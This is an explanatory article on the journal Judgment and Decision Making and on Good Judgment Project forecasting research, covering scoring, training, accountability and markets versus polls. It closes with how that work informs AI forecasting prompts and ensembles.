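# Judgment and Decision Making: the journal, its forecasting-tournament research and the influence on AI forecasting

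## The journal and the Good Judgment Project

*Judgment and Decision Making* is an open-access psychology journal founded in 2006 by Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. The European Association for Decision Making and the Society for Judgment and Decision Making share it as their official journal, and Cambridge University Press has published it since January 2023. The research field of the same name studies how people make judgments and decisions, how they should make them, and what would help them do it better. The journal's articles are mostly experimental and extend beyond psychology into economics and philosophy.

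Several of those articles came out of the Good Judgment Project, a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also of the University of Pennsylvania. The team won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In such a tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. People who forecast AI progress and people who build AI systems that forecast have since borrowed from this research, sometimes from the journal's papers and sometimes only from the wider project.

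### A journal with one producer

In *A Journal of Judgment and Decision Making*, Baron (2005) argued for a free online journal in the December newsletter of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Reviewers already worked unpaid, so subscriptions paid for little and kept readers out. Baron searched a worldwide library catalogue and found that, of about 2,000 relevant libraries, 721 held *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* and 153 held the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, two of the field's main outlets. Baron estimated that free web access would increase the potential readership by about 500%, but admitted that the field's need for more journal space was a weaker argument. The proposal ended with a forecast that the journal had a better than even chance of success and would cost the society little if it failed.

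The first issue came out in 2006, and for the next 17 years Baron produced the journal, using free software to turn authors' files into finished articles. Authors paid nothing. Baron (2010) reported in *Acknowledgments and report, February 2010* that the journal received 108 submissions in 2009 and that the median rejection took one day. By 2019, submissions had grown "to the point of becoming a burden", as Baron and Glöckner wrote in *Report and acknowledgments for the year 2019*, and Baron was already warning that someone else would have to take over production some day. The handover to Cambridge came at the end of 2022.

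The journal was early in asking authors to publish their data, though accounts differ on how early. *The transition to an established publisher* (Baron, Dhami and Glöckner, 2024) dates the requirement to 2009. *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, 2017) reports no explicit policy before 2011, when the editors began encouraging authors to submit raw data for review and posting the files alongside accepted articles. Its counts make a strict requirement from 2009 seem unlikely. Among articles with conventionally reported statistical tests, 11 of 128 had open data up to February 2011, compared with 118 of 135 from April 2011 to the end of 2014. In the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, which had no such policy, the counts were 0 of 117 in the first period and 2 of 118 in the second.

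The policy made more data public. Nuijten and colleagues had also expected it to reduce misreporting, but they found no such effect. In the average article, the share of test results with a p-value that did not match the other figures reported with it was 9.7% before the change and 11.0% afterwards. The comparison journal's share fell from 9.1% to 7.0%, but the difference between the two journals' trends was not statistically significant.

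The journal has stayed open access under Cambridge. Authors pay a charge only if their institution has no agreement with the publisher and they have money earmarked for publishing. Other authors without such an agreement can apply for a waiver, which Cambridge should grant by default. Cambridge now publishes each article when it is ready, in a single annual volume.

In 2023 the journal received 322 submissions, 264 of them new and 58 of them revisions. It published 33 original articles, compared with about 50 in a usual year. Readers opened the full text of its articles 497,520 times. The acceptance rate was 16%, which Baron and colleagues think is an underestimate because many papers that had passed the first screening were still with editors or under revision.

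Rachel Croson of the University of Minnesota, Mandeep Dhami of Middlesex University London and Andreas Glöckner of the University of Cologne now edit the journal, according to its Cambridge site. Croson replaced Baron, most likely around June 2026. In December 2025 the Society for Judgment and Decision Making (2025) circulated a call for a new co-editor who could start receiving manuscripts on 1 June 2026, with Baron to become an associate editor. The Society for Judgment and Decision Making (2026) still listed Baron as journal editor in its March newsletter, and the society did so again in June, but both entries were in a list of its 2025–2026 executive board, which may have been out of date.

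### How the tournament worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based teams each recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities and combined them into the most accurate forecasts they could. All five teams were scored by the same measure of accuracy. The contest ran for four seasons. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the Good Judgment Project's first two, from September 2011 to April 2012 and from June 2012 to April 2013.

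Eighty-five questions counted towards the scores in the first season and 114 in the second. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office as Italy's leader before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, and forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

The forecasters were volunteers, not a representative sample. Entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. About 83% of those admitted were men, 76% were US citizens, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The project paid everyone who answered enough questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second. Accurate forecasters received no extra money, only a place on the leader boards.

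Mellers and colleagues built experiments into their entry. The first season began with 2,246 people, whom the team assigned at random to one of twelve conditions. These crossed three kinds of preparation (no training, training in building scenarios, training in probability) with four ways of working:

- alone
- alone, but with sight of how other people's forecasts were spread
- in a team of up to 25 that talked on a website
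- in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as a probability

Random assignment matters here because keen or clever people might otherwise have chosen to join teams, making teamwork look more effective than it is. The second season was less cleanly randomised because most participants were returning, and those whose condition still existed stayed in it. The researchers randomised only newcomers and people whose previous condition no longer existed.

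At the end of the first season, the project put the five best performers from each of the twelve conditions into five elite teams of twelve and called these 60 people superforecasters. They are usually described as "the top 2%", although 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3%. Because the project took five from every condition, someone who did well in a weak condition could be selected ahead of a more accurate forecaster from a strong one.

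### Scoring a forecast

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. For a yes/no question, the scorer compares the probability of each outcome with what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the other), squares both gaps and adds them. Take a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance, and so gives 30% to its not happening:

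- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98

On this version of the Brier score, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens. Much other work on forecasting uses only the first of the two squared terms, which halves every score, so readers need to check which version each paper uses before comparing results.

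Forecasters gain nothing under this rule by reporting a probability they don't believe. If someone believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 4(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The project averaged each person's scores over the days a question was open and then over questions, so a bad forecast hurt a forecaster's score less if they corrected it early than if they left it unchanged.

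An average Brier score mixes skill with luck in the questions. Mellers and colleagues therefore split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. In the formula, calibration is an error term, so zero is ideal. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. A forecaster who always gave the long-run average would have perfect calibration and no resolution. Variability depends only on how often the events occur overall, and it is largest when they happen about half the time. This is why rain is harder to forecast in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

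The project's forecasters were well calibrated on the whole but somewhat overconfident. They did worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. It was a natural starting point for many of the questions, but forecasts based on it can still be badly wrong when something unlikely happens. One question in September 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.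 Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored, and untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. One question isn't enough to conclude that the teams reasoned badly, so the project judged people on dozens.

### What the project found, and where it published

Training and teamwork both improved accuracy in both seasons. The elite teams did far better than anyone else in the second. These are the average Brier scores by when people made their forecasts, for second-season questions that stayed open at least a month:

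| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams (superforecasters) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. If the first season's rankings had been mostly luck, the 60 superforecasters should have fallen back towards the average in the second season, but they did not. Mellers and colleagues conclude that forecasting is at least partly a skill, which seems right.

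They also credit the elite teams with speeding up the growth of that skill, but the evidence for this is weaker. The project put all 60 superforecasters into elite teams, so there was no equally skilled group in ordinary teams for comparison. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Talent, skilled teammates and effort all contributed to the gap, and the study's design provides no way to separate their effects.

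Those results appeared in *Psychological Science*, and most of the project's other main findings also appeared outside *Judgment and Decision Making*. The team's best method for combining forecasts gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0 or 1. The papers on those methods appeared in *Decision Analysis*, the *International Journal of Forecasting* and the *Annals of Applied Statistics*. A large comparison of prediction markets with polls of forecasters followed in *Management Science* in 2017. *Forecasting Tournaments*, an overview in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, attributes the project's win over the simple average of the crowd to the combination of training, teams and markets, elite groups, and algorithms.

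The journal published narrower studies from the same programme on training and accountability, on how prediction markets compare with directly stated probabilities, and on what distinguishes good forecasters. Some of the people involved also worked on the journal. Baron co-authored project papers while editing it, including the *Psychological Science* article. Mellers and David Mandel of Defence Research and Development Canada were associate editors in 2023.

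Forecasting is a small part of what the journal is known for. None of its ten most-viewed articles in 2023 came from the tournament. The list that Baron and colleagues published starts with a study of how people respond to "pseudo-profound bullshit" and includes a questionnaire for measuring risk-taking and a reanalysis of the claim that judges rule more harshly when they are hungry.

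## Forecasting training and accountability, and their use in AI forecasting

The Good Judgment Project gave a short online course to some of its forecasters but not others. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the two groups over all four seasons of the tournament and found that the course made people somewhat more accurate. A second paper in the journal, published in 2017, tested whether it is better to judge forecasters on their results or on their reasoning. People who forecast AI later adopted the course's advice, mainly to start from base rates. Researchers have since tried similar advice on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

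### The CHAMPS KNOW course

The project revised the course repeatedly, starting with two versions in the first season. One taught people to reason with probabilities by starting from comparable past cases, looking at historical trends, averaging several estimates, using mathematical models and watching for common biases. The other taught people to build scenarios, much as intelligence analysts already learn to do, by questioning assumptions, looking for the main causes and imagining the best and worst cases.

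The team merged the two versions for the second season and added graphics and checks on learning. For the third it revised the advice after watching its best forecasters, and added a part on politics. This became CHAMPS KNOW, named after its ten principles:

- Comparison classes: find similar past cases and work out their base rate
- Hunt for information
- Adjust forecasts as news arrives and time passes
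- Mathematical and statistical models: use them where they exist
- Post-mortems: go back over old forecasts, good and bad
- Select where to put effort
- Know the power players, what they want and what they can do
- Norms: learn the rules of institutions such as the United Nations
- Other perspectives: don't overlook pressure from below, such as populist movements
- Wildcards: remember that nobody can foresee some shocks

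The fourth season's course was almost the same. The main change was to "select", which had meant choosing questions where forecasters had an edge and now meant deciding how much effort each question deserved.

### Gains over four seasons

These are the results for people who attempted more than 30 questions in a season:

| Season | Group | People | Average Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
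| 1 | No training | 152 | 0.42 | |
| 1 | Probability course | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario course | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | No training | 194 | 0.39 | |
| 2 | Merged course | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | No training | 116 | 0.34 | |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | No training | 131 | 0.38 | |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper contains errors that could mislead a reader. Its abstract gives the gains as 6 to 11%, omitting the 12% gain in the second season. More seriously, the text swaps the trained and untrained groups in the fourth season, so training appears to have made people forecast worse. The main table lists the groups correctly. A separate breakdown confirms this, because it includes 119 untrained newcomers in that season, more than the 102 people the text gives for the entire untrained group.

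Because the project assigned newcomers at random in every season, the course is the most likely cause of the gains. But the untrained group received no substitute course, so some of the benefit may have come from extra motivation. The 30-question minimum also applied after random assignment, so if the course discouraged a particular kind of forecaster from continuing, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

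Trained people also revised their forecasts more often. In the first season they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained people, and in the third they made 4.27, compared with 1.90. Under the project's day-by-day scoring, someone who updated a forecast after reading the news would score better without being any better at the initial judgment. Chang and colleagues found that extra updating accounted for part of the gain in the first and third seasons. Training still predicted accuracy in every season once they allowed for updating, so updating probably didn't explain the whole effect. The later versions of the course told people to update, so it seems fair to count the gain from updating as a benefit of training.

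Experience alone did not help. In the third season, untrained veterans averaged 0.36 and untrained newcomers 0.33. The course's effect on newcomers was also less certain than its overall effect. Their gains in the last three seasons were 10%, 3% and 7%, none of them statistically significant on its own.

### Which principles mattered

In the fourth season, the project added check boxes so that trained forecasters could mark which of the ten principles they had used when they explained a forecast. They ticked at least one box in 69% of 6,714 explanations. Forecasts explained with comparison classes had the best average score, 0.17 (lower is better), followed by those explained with models or "select", at 0.26 each. The average was 0.63 for "other perspectives" and 1.04 for post-mortems. It was 0.37 when no box was ticked and 0.49 for untrained forecasters' explanations. Only comparison classes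 had a statistically significant association with better accuracy, and only post-mortems and "other perspectives" had one with worse accuracy.

These results don't show which practices work, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick and on which questions. Chang and colleagues point out that people normally write a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong, so the bad score is weak evidence of whether post-mortems help. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, wondered whether the good result for comparison classes had a similar explanation, because questions with an obvious set of past cases may be easier.

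Adjusting for the difficulty of each question would reduce that problem. Chang and colleagues label the scores as standardised, which should mean they made this adjustment. But standardised scores should centre on zero, and every average in the table is well above zero. The scores look more like raw Brier scores, in which case easy questions could explain much of the pattern.

The first season is a better test of the course's content because the project randomly assigned people to the probability or scenario version. Only the probability version taught comparison classes, yet the two groups were equally accurate. This weakens the case that base rates were the main reason the training worked, though it doesn't show that they are useless. Chang and colleagues caution against dismissing the other principles and suggest testing each one separately.

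### Judging results or reasoning

Psychologists had mostly recommended judging people on how they reach decisions, because they worried that pressure for results makes people anxious and more inclined to stick with failing choices. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in the tournament's fourth season, in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. The main experiment had 1,850 forecasters, about a third working alone and the rest in teams. All took the CHAMPS KNOW course, which lasted 90 minutes according to this paper but under an hour according to the 2016 paper.

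The project then randomly assigned people to different scoring systems. It told one group that only accuracy counted and gave them Brier scores as questions closed. It told another that only the quality of their reasoning counted and gave them a monthly score out of 100. A hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

Half of the reasoning score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons: forecasting often on the same question, linking to sources, opening news stories on the site and writing explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course.

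The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored those averages:

| What the project judged | Brier score of the averaged forecasts |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 |
| Results and reasoning | 0.297 |
| Reasoning | 0.330 |

Forecasters judged on results extended their lead over those judged on reasoning during the season. The difference between individuals was much smaller, at about 0.018 on the Brier score, and was not statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those judged only on results.

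It is hard to know how much of this gap was due to accountability, because the groups also received different feedback. People judged on reasoning could see how questions turned out, but got no detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. People judged on results saw their accuracy scores about three times a month, and may have done better because of this feedback rather than because they were held accountable for results. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that different guidelines, or more detailed feedback on reasoning, might have narrowed the gap.

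Judging forecasters on their reasoning did help them share what they knew. When other forecasters read an explanation from the reasoning group, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the results group. About 85% of all such changes were improvements. The average improvement per change was similar for all three groups, so the reasoning group's explanations persuaded readers more often but didn't improve each changed forecast by more. An organisation whose analysts must brief others might still reasonably prefer the hybrid system, which lost little accuracy.

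The paper's claim that accountability itself improves forecasting has weaker support. The averaged forecasts of a no-accountability group scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for people judged on results. But the no-accountability forecasters used a separate platform, faced fewer entry requirements, and received neither training nor feedback. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were poorly matched and that they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

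### Why training may not improve the average

To check whether training explained that gap, the researchers compared trained and untrained forecasters among those judged on results. The averaged forecasts of the trained people scored worse (0.277) than those of the untrained people (0.269), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2016 paper, however, found a 7% gain for trained individuals in the same season.

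Both results can be true. Suppose several people forecast the same event. Let *o* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, let *p* be one person's forecast, and let *m* be the average of all the forecasts. Then

average of (*p* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + average of (*p* − *m*)²

The typical individual's error equals the error of the averaged forecast plus the spread of the forecasts around that average. Training that only reduces the spread will make individuals more accurate without changing the averaged forecast.

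For example, one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. If it happens, they score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. Had both said 70%, each would have scored 0.18. Their combined forecast is 70% in both cases, which scores 0.18.

Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training reduced overconfidence, which could well bring extreme forecasts closer to the rest. Neither paper tested this explanation, and one non-significant comparison is not strong evidence that training never helps a crowd. Still, a platform that publishes only a combined forecast would probably gain less from a training course than the 6 to 12% that individuals gained.

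### Advice for AI forecasters

Kokotajlo wrote the post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to accompany its shorter 2019 review of the same title. The review cites the journal's 2016 paper, including the 0.17 score for comparison classes. It lists 15 things that are associated with good forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance in the same area comes first, followed by making more forecasts on the same question. The one-hour course is seventh, and the "outside view", meaning a forecast based on similar past cases, is twelfth.

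Kokotajlo nevertheless recommended that AI Impacts use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". He argued that the course teaches general skills, and that people who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead had also been more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, and AI Impacts thought a similar gain in warning time before important AI milestones would be extremely useful.

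Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, while many questions about AI concern much longer periods and events with no clear precedent. Kokotajlo acknowledged this objection and noted that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years out. A superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that continued falls in computing hardware prices would be fairly easy to predict, but that the appearance of new technologies would be very difficult to predict.

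People may also disagree about which past cases to use. Someone who compares advanced AI with earlier inventions will start from a very different base rate than someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own comparison and no base rate can settle the argument. Two years later Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term "outside view" because people were using it for too many kinds of reasoning. The advice to count similar cases still holds, but only where forecasters can agree on which cases are similar.

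Some of the top forecasters on Foretell, a forecasting platform for technology and security policy, followed similar advice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started the platform as a pilot project. Pineda (2020), in *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, interviewed some of the people in its top 1–2%. They started from a base rate or historical trend, adjusted it for the details of the case, and then updated often, usually in small steps. Nuño Sempere, who led the rankings at the time, updated about once a week and considered a change of 5 to 10 percentage points large.

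Pineda also passes on a rule for events with no recorded precedent. If something has not happened in the last *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 1), so after four weeks without the event, the chance for the fifth is 20%. Laplace's rule, the usual form, has *n* + 2 in the denominator and gives about 17%.

The interviews are weak evidence that these habits cause success. Foretell had more than 500 forecasters but had scored only 20 questions, so luck must have helped some of them reach the top. Pineda also did not report whether lower-ranked forecasters worked differently. The article credits the Good Judgment Project with showing the value of training and teamwork, but cites neither of the journal's papers. Its advice on updating relies on a magazine article by Pavel Atanasov, who co-wrote the 2017 accountability paper.

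According to Founders Pledge, which advises donors, the design of the Foretell platform also followed a suggestion by Tetlock and others to combine broad scenarios with probability forecasts on narrower questions. Foretell later became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER's *Sneak peek* (2022) announced the platform's own training programme, commissioned from a partner called Pytho.

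### Prompts for language models

A prompt, the written instruction a user gives a language model, is a much cheaper way to pass on forecasting advice than a course. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote this study and both Chang papers, but the study cites neither Chang paper. It credits the base-rate prompt to *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

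The first experiment used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each answered 100 yes/no questions that closed in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared a control prompt, which asked only for a probability, with 37 alternatives, including prompts that told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events, told it that it was a superforecaster, or offered it a tip.

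The table below gives the change in Brier score for some of these prompts, where negative numbers mean better forecasts. The study uses the halved version of the score, so doubling these changes makes them comparable with the journal's figures. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many prompts.

| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
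|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Weigh several comparison classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Start from a prior and apply Bayes' rule to each new fact | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

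The main analysis accounted for the repeated use of the same questions and models. The simpler analysis treated nearly 400 comparisons per prompt as independent, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. The abstract's statement that base rates bring "slight benefits" depends on this weaker test. The main estimate for the base-rate prompt is equivalent to 0.022 on the journal's scale, about the size of the course's smallest gain for people, but the study cannot rule out a true effect of zero.

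The evidence that the Bayesian prompt did harm is stronger, because the effect appears in both analyses. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The prompt also asked the models to update on each new piece of information but gave them only the question, so they had to come up with the evidence themselves. Their forecasts were bolder, averaging 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step also produced bolder forecasts but did not make them worse, so boldness alone doesn't explain the harm.

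A second experiment combined the more promising prompts and added others from earlier research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. It also included o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. None of the 18 prompts reliably improved accuracy. Base-rate advice combined with step-by-step reasoning made no difference in the main analysis. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made forecasts worse by 0.023.

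These results are compatible with the gains from training people, because human forecasters took a course and then had months to look things up, revise their answers and see their scores, while the models read a paragraph and answered once. The models are also old now, and the researchers did not try the Bayesian prompt on o1 or o1-mini, so its effect on models that reason at length is unknown from this study.

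Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that larger gains would probably need other methods, such as further training, better search for information or systems that work through a question in several steps. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for large-scale training to reach superforecaster-level accuracy. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which cites the prompt study, is part of newer work on AI agents that forecast.

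## Prediction markets compared with asking for probabilities

An organisation that wants forecasts from a group can ask its members for probabilities or let them trade in a prediction market. Economists have tended to favour markets, because anyone who thinks an event is more likely than the price implies can expect to profit by buying. Trading should therefore move the price towards the traders' combined knowledge, so asking them what they think should add nothing. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested this on Good Judgment Project traders in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* and found that the traders' answers did add information beyond the price.

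### Asking traders what they believe

In the tournament's third season, the project randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market. Before placing each order, they had to estimate the probability of the event on a scale from 0 to 100. The study covered 113 yes/no questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election, and relied mainly on about 37,000 orders that led to trades.

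Earlier comparisons had usually set traders against a separate group of survey respondents. The traders had chosen to trade, so they may have been keener or better informed, and they could see prices that the respondents could not. In the study by Dana and colleagues, the same people traded and stated probabilities, seeing the same information for both. Markets and surveys also combine opinions differently, and surveys often use a simple average. To make that part of the comparison fairer, the researchers combined the stated probabilities using an algorithm that the project had tuned on other forecasters in an earlier season.

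Traders saw the latest price and the best offers before they stated a probability, so their answers already contained some of the market's information. The experiment therefore shows what asking for probabilities adds to a market, but not how well the same people would have forecast without one.

A separate two-year experiment is better evidence on that point. It randomly assigned people to markets or to "prediction polls", in which they stated probabilities and received accuracy scores. Atanasov reported in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls' combined forecasts had 10 to 20% less error than the markets across almost 300 questions.

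### From a simple average to a better forecast

These are the Brier scores from the 2019 study as each step was added, on the scale from 0 (perfect) to 2:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Same, with more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| Same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and the extremized forecast | 0.210 |

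The simple average did much worse than the market. The algorithm improved on that average mostly by dropping old forecasts and favouring people with good records. It gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 and then raised that weight to the fourth power, so the least accurate forecaster counted one ten-thousandth as much as the most accurate. Extremizing provided only about a tenth of the total improvement.

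The extremizing formula comes from a 2014 paper by Baron, Mellers and others in *Decision Analysis*. It replaces a combined probability *p* with

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where a larger *a* pushes the forecast further from 50%. Dana and colleagues used *a* = 2, which turns 70% into about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.18 to 0.05. If it does not, the score rises from 0.98 to 1.43. This trade is worthwhile only if events with a combined forecast of 70% actually happen more than about 77% of the time.

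Averaged forecasts may be too close to 50% for two reasons. Random error tends to pull people's answers towards the middle of the scale, and each person's forecast leaves out what the others know. Suppose two people start at 50%, see independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Each piece of evidence supports odds of 7 to 3, so together they support odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, which is what the extremizing formula gives with *a* = 2. If both people had seen the same evidence, 70% would have been right and extremizing would have made the forecast worse. Traders can already learn from one another through the price, which may be why extremizing did not improve the market prices.

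The final combination of stated probabilities scored better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Only the average of prices and stated probabilities beat prices significantly (p = 0.004), although both scored 0.210. Half of that average is the price, so its advantage over the price varied less from question to question. It was more accurate than the price on 85% of the questions.

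The paper describes the stated probabilities as 12% better than prices, but its rounded mean scores imply about 7%. It also converts the two scores into the probability given to the correct answer, which is 67.6% for stated probabilities and 66.3% for prices. These percentages match the mean scores, so the 12% looks like a mistake.

Asking for probabilities helped most when the outcome was far off. In the first half of a question's life, stated probabilities scored better than prices, at 0.232 compared with 0.271. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 compared with 0.191. Prices also did relatively badly when there was a wide gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, which is a sign of thin trading. An organisation could therefore get much of the benefit with less work by asking for probabilities only early on. When the researchers used stated probabilities only for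 the first 30 days of each question, the combined score was 0.218, which achieved about half of the full gain over prices.

The market in this experiment may have been fairly weak. As in the rest of the tournament, the project paid people for taking part, whether or not their trades made a profit. The ten most active traders placed about a third of all orders. Play-money markets have done well elsewhere, but Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that thousands of traders with real money at stake might do better.

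The journal also corrected one of the paper's charts in May 2019 and recorded the change in a corrigendum to *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2023). The original chart plotted both answers to each yes/no question, which forced its two halves to mirror each other. The corrected version shows that prices were usually higher than the stated probabilities. The correction concerns only this chart, not the accuracy scores.

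### Did a market beat intelligence reports?

The journal also published a dispute over a market run inside the US intelligence community. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the market, where analysts traded with points. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied.

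On average, the market's forecasts were 0.302 away from the outcome (counted as 0 or 1) and the reports' implied forecasts were 0.416 away. The market had newer information, because its questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. If that explained its advantage, the advantage should have been larger for questions with longer delays, but it was smaller. When readers adjusted the reports' implied probabilities for recent events, their average error fell only to 0.394.

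Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers may have been reporting their own opinions. They had to give a personal forecast on each question just before estimating what the report implied, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel also found that the personal forecasts of the five readers, who worked separately, were about as accurate as the market. On the 0–1 version of the Brier score, they scored 0.194 and the market 0.188. The implied forecasts were less accurate, at 0.252, so the readers lost accuracy when they tried to turn a report into a number.

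Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events should be correlated even without bias. For example, someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then accurately copies a forecast from a weather site will produce two similar lists. As a baseline, they compared each reader's implied probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader, and they estimated that bias explained about 12% of the variation in the implied probabilities. They added that they had meant to measure how readers understood the reports, not what their writers privately believed.

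The reply answers the charge of bias fairly well, but it does not justify the broader claim that crowds beat experts. Readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. The market was more accurate than the readers' estimates, which is a good argument for putting numbers in the reports but much weaker evidence that the market was more accurate than the analysts who wrote them. Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts and the market would answer the same questions directly.

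A similar problem affects the popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The claim is based on a comparison with the intelligence community's prediction market, not with individual analysts. In 2013–14 the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts scored 0.15 and the market scored 0.23, a gap of about 35%. Some of that gap may reflect the advantage of polls over markets, and the comparison doesn't show how a typical superforecaster would do against a typical analyst.

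### Combining forecasts from language models

People who build AI forecasters face the same choices about averaging, weighting and extremizing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed accounts, describes a system from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs a language model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news independently. A supervising model looks for disagreements between the runs and searches for evidence to settle them. The system then extremizes the result.

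On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, a single run scored 0.118 and the simple average of ten runs scored 0.114. These scores and the others for AI systems below use the 0–1 version of the Brier score. Extremizing the average lowered the score to 0.108, an improvement nearly twice as large as the one in the 2019 market experiment when both are on the same scale.

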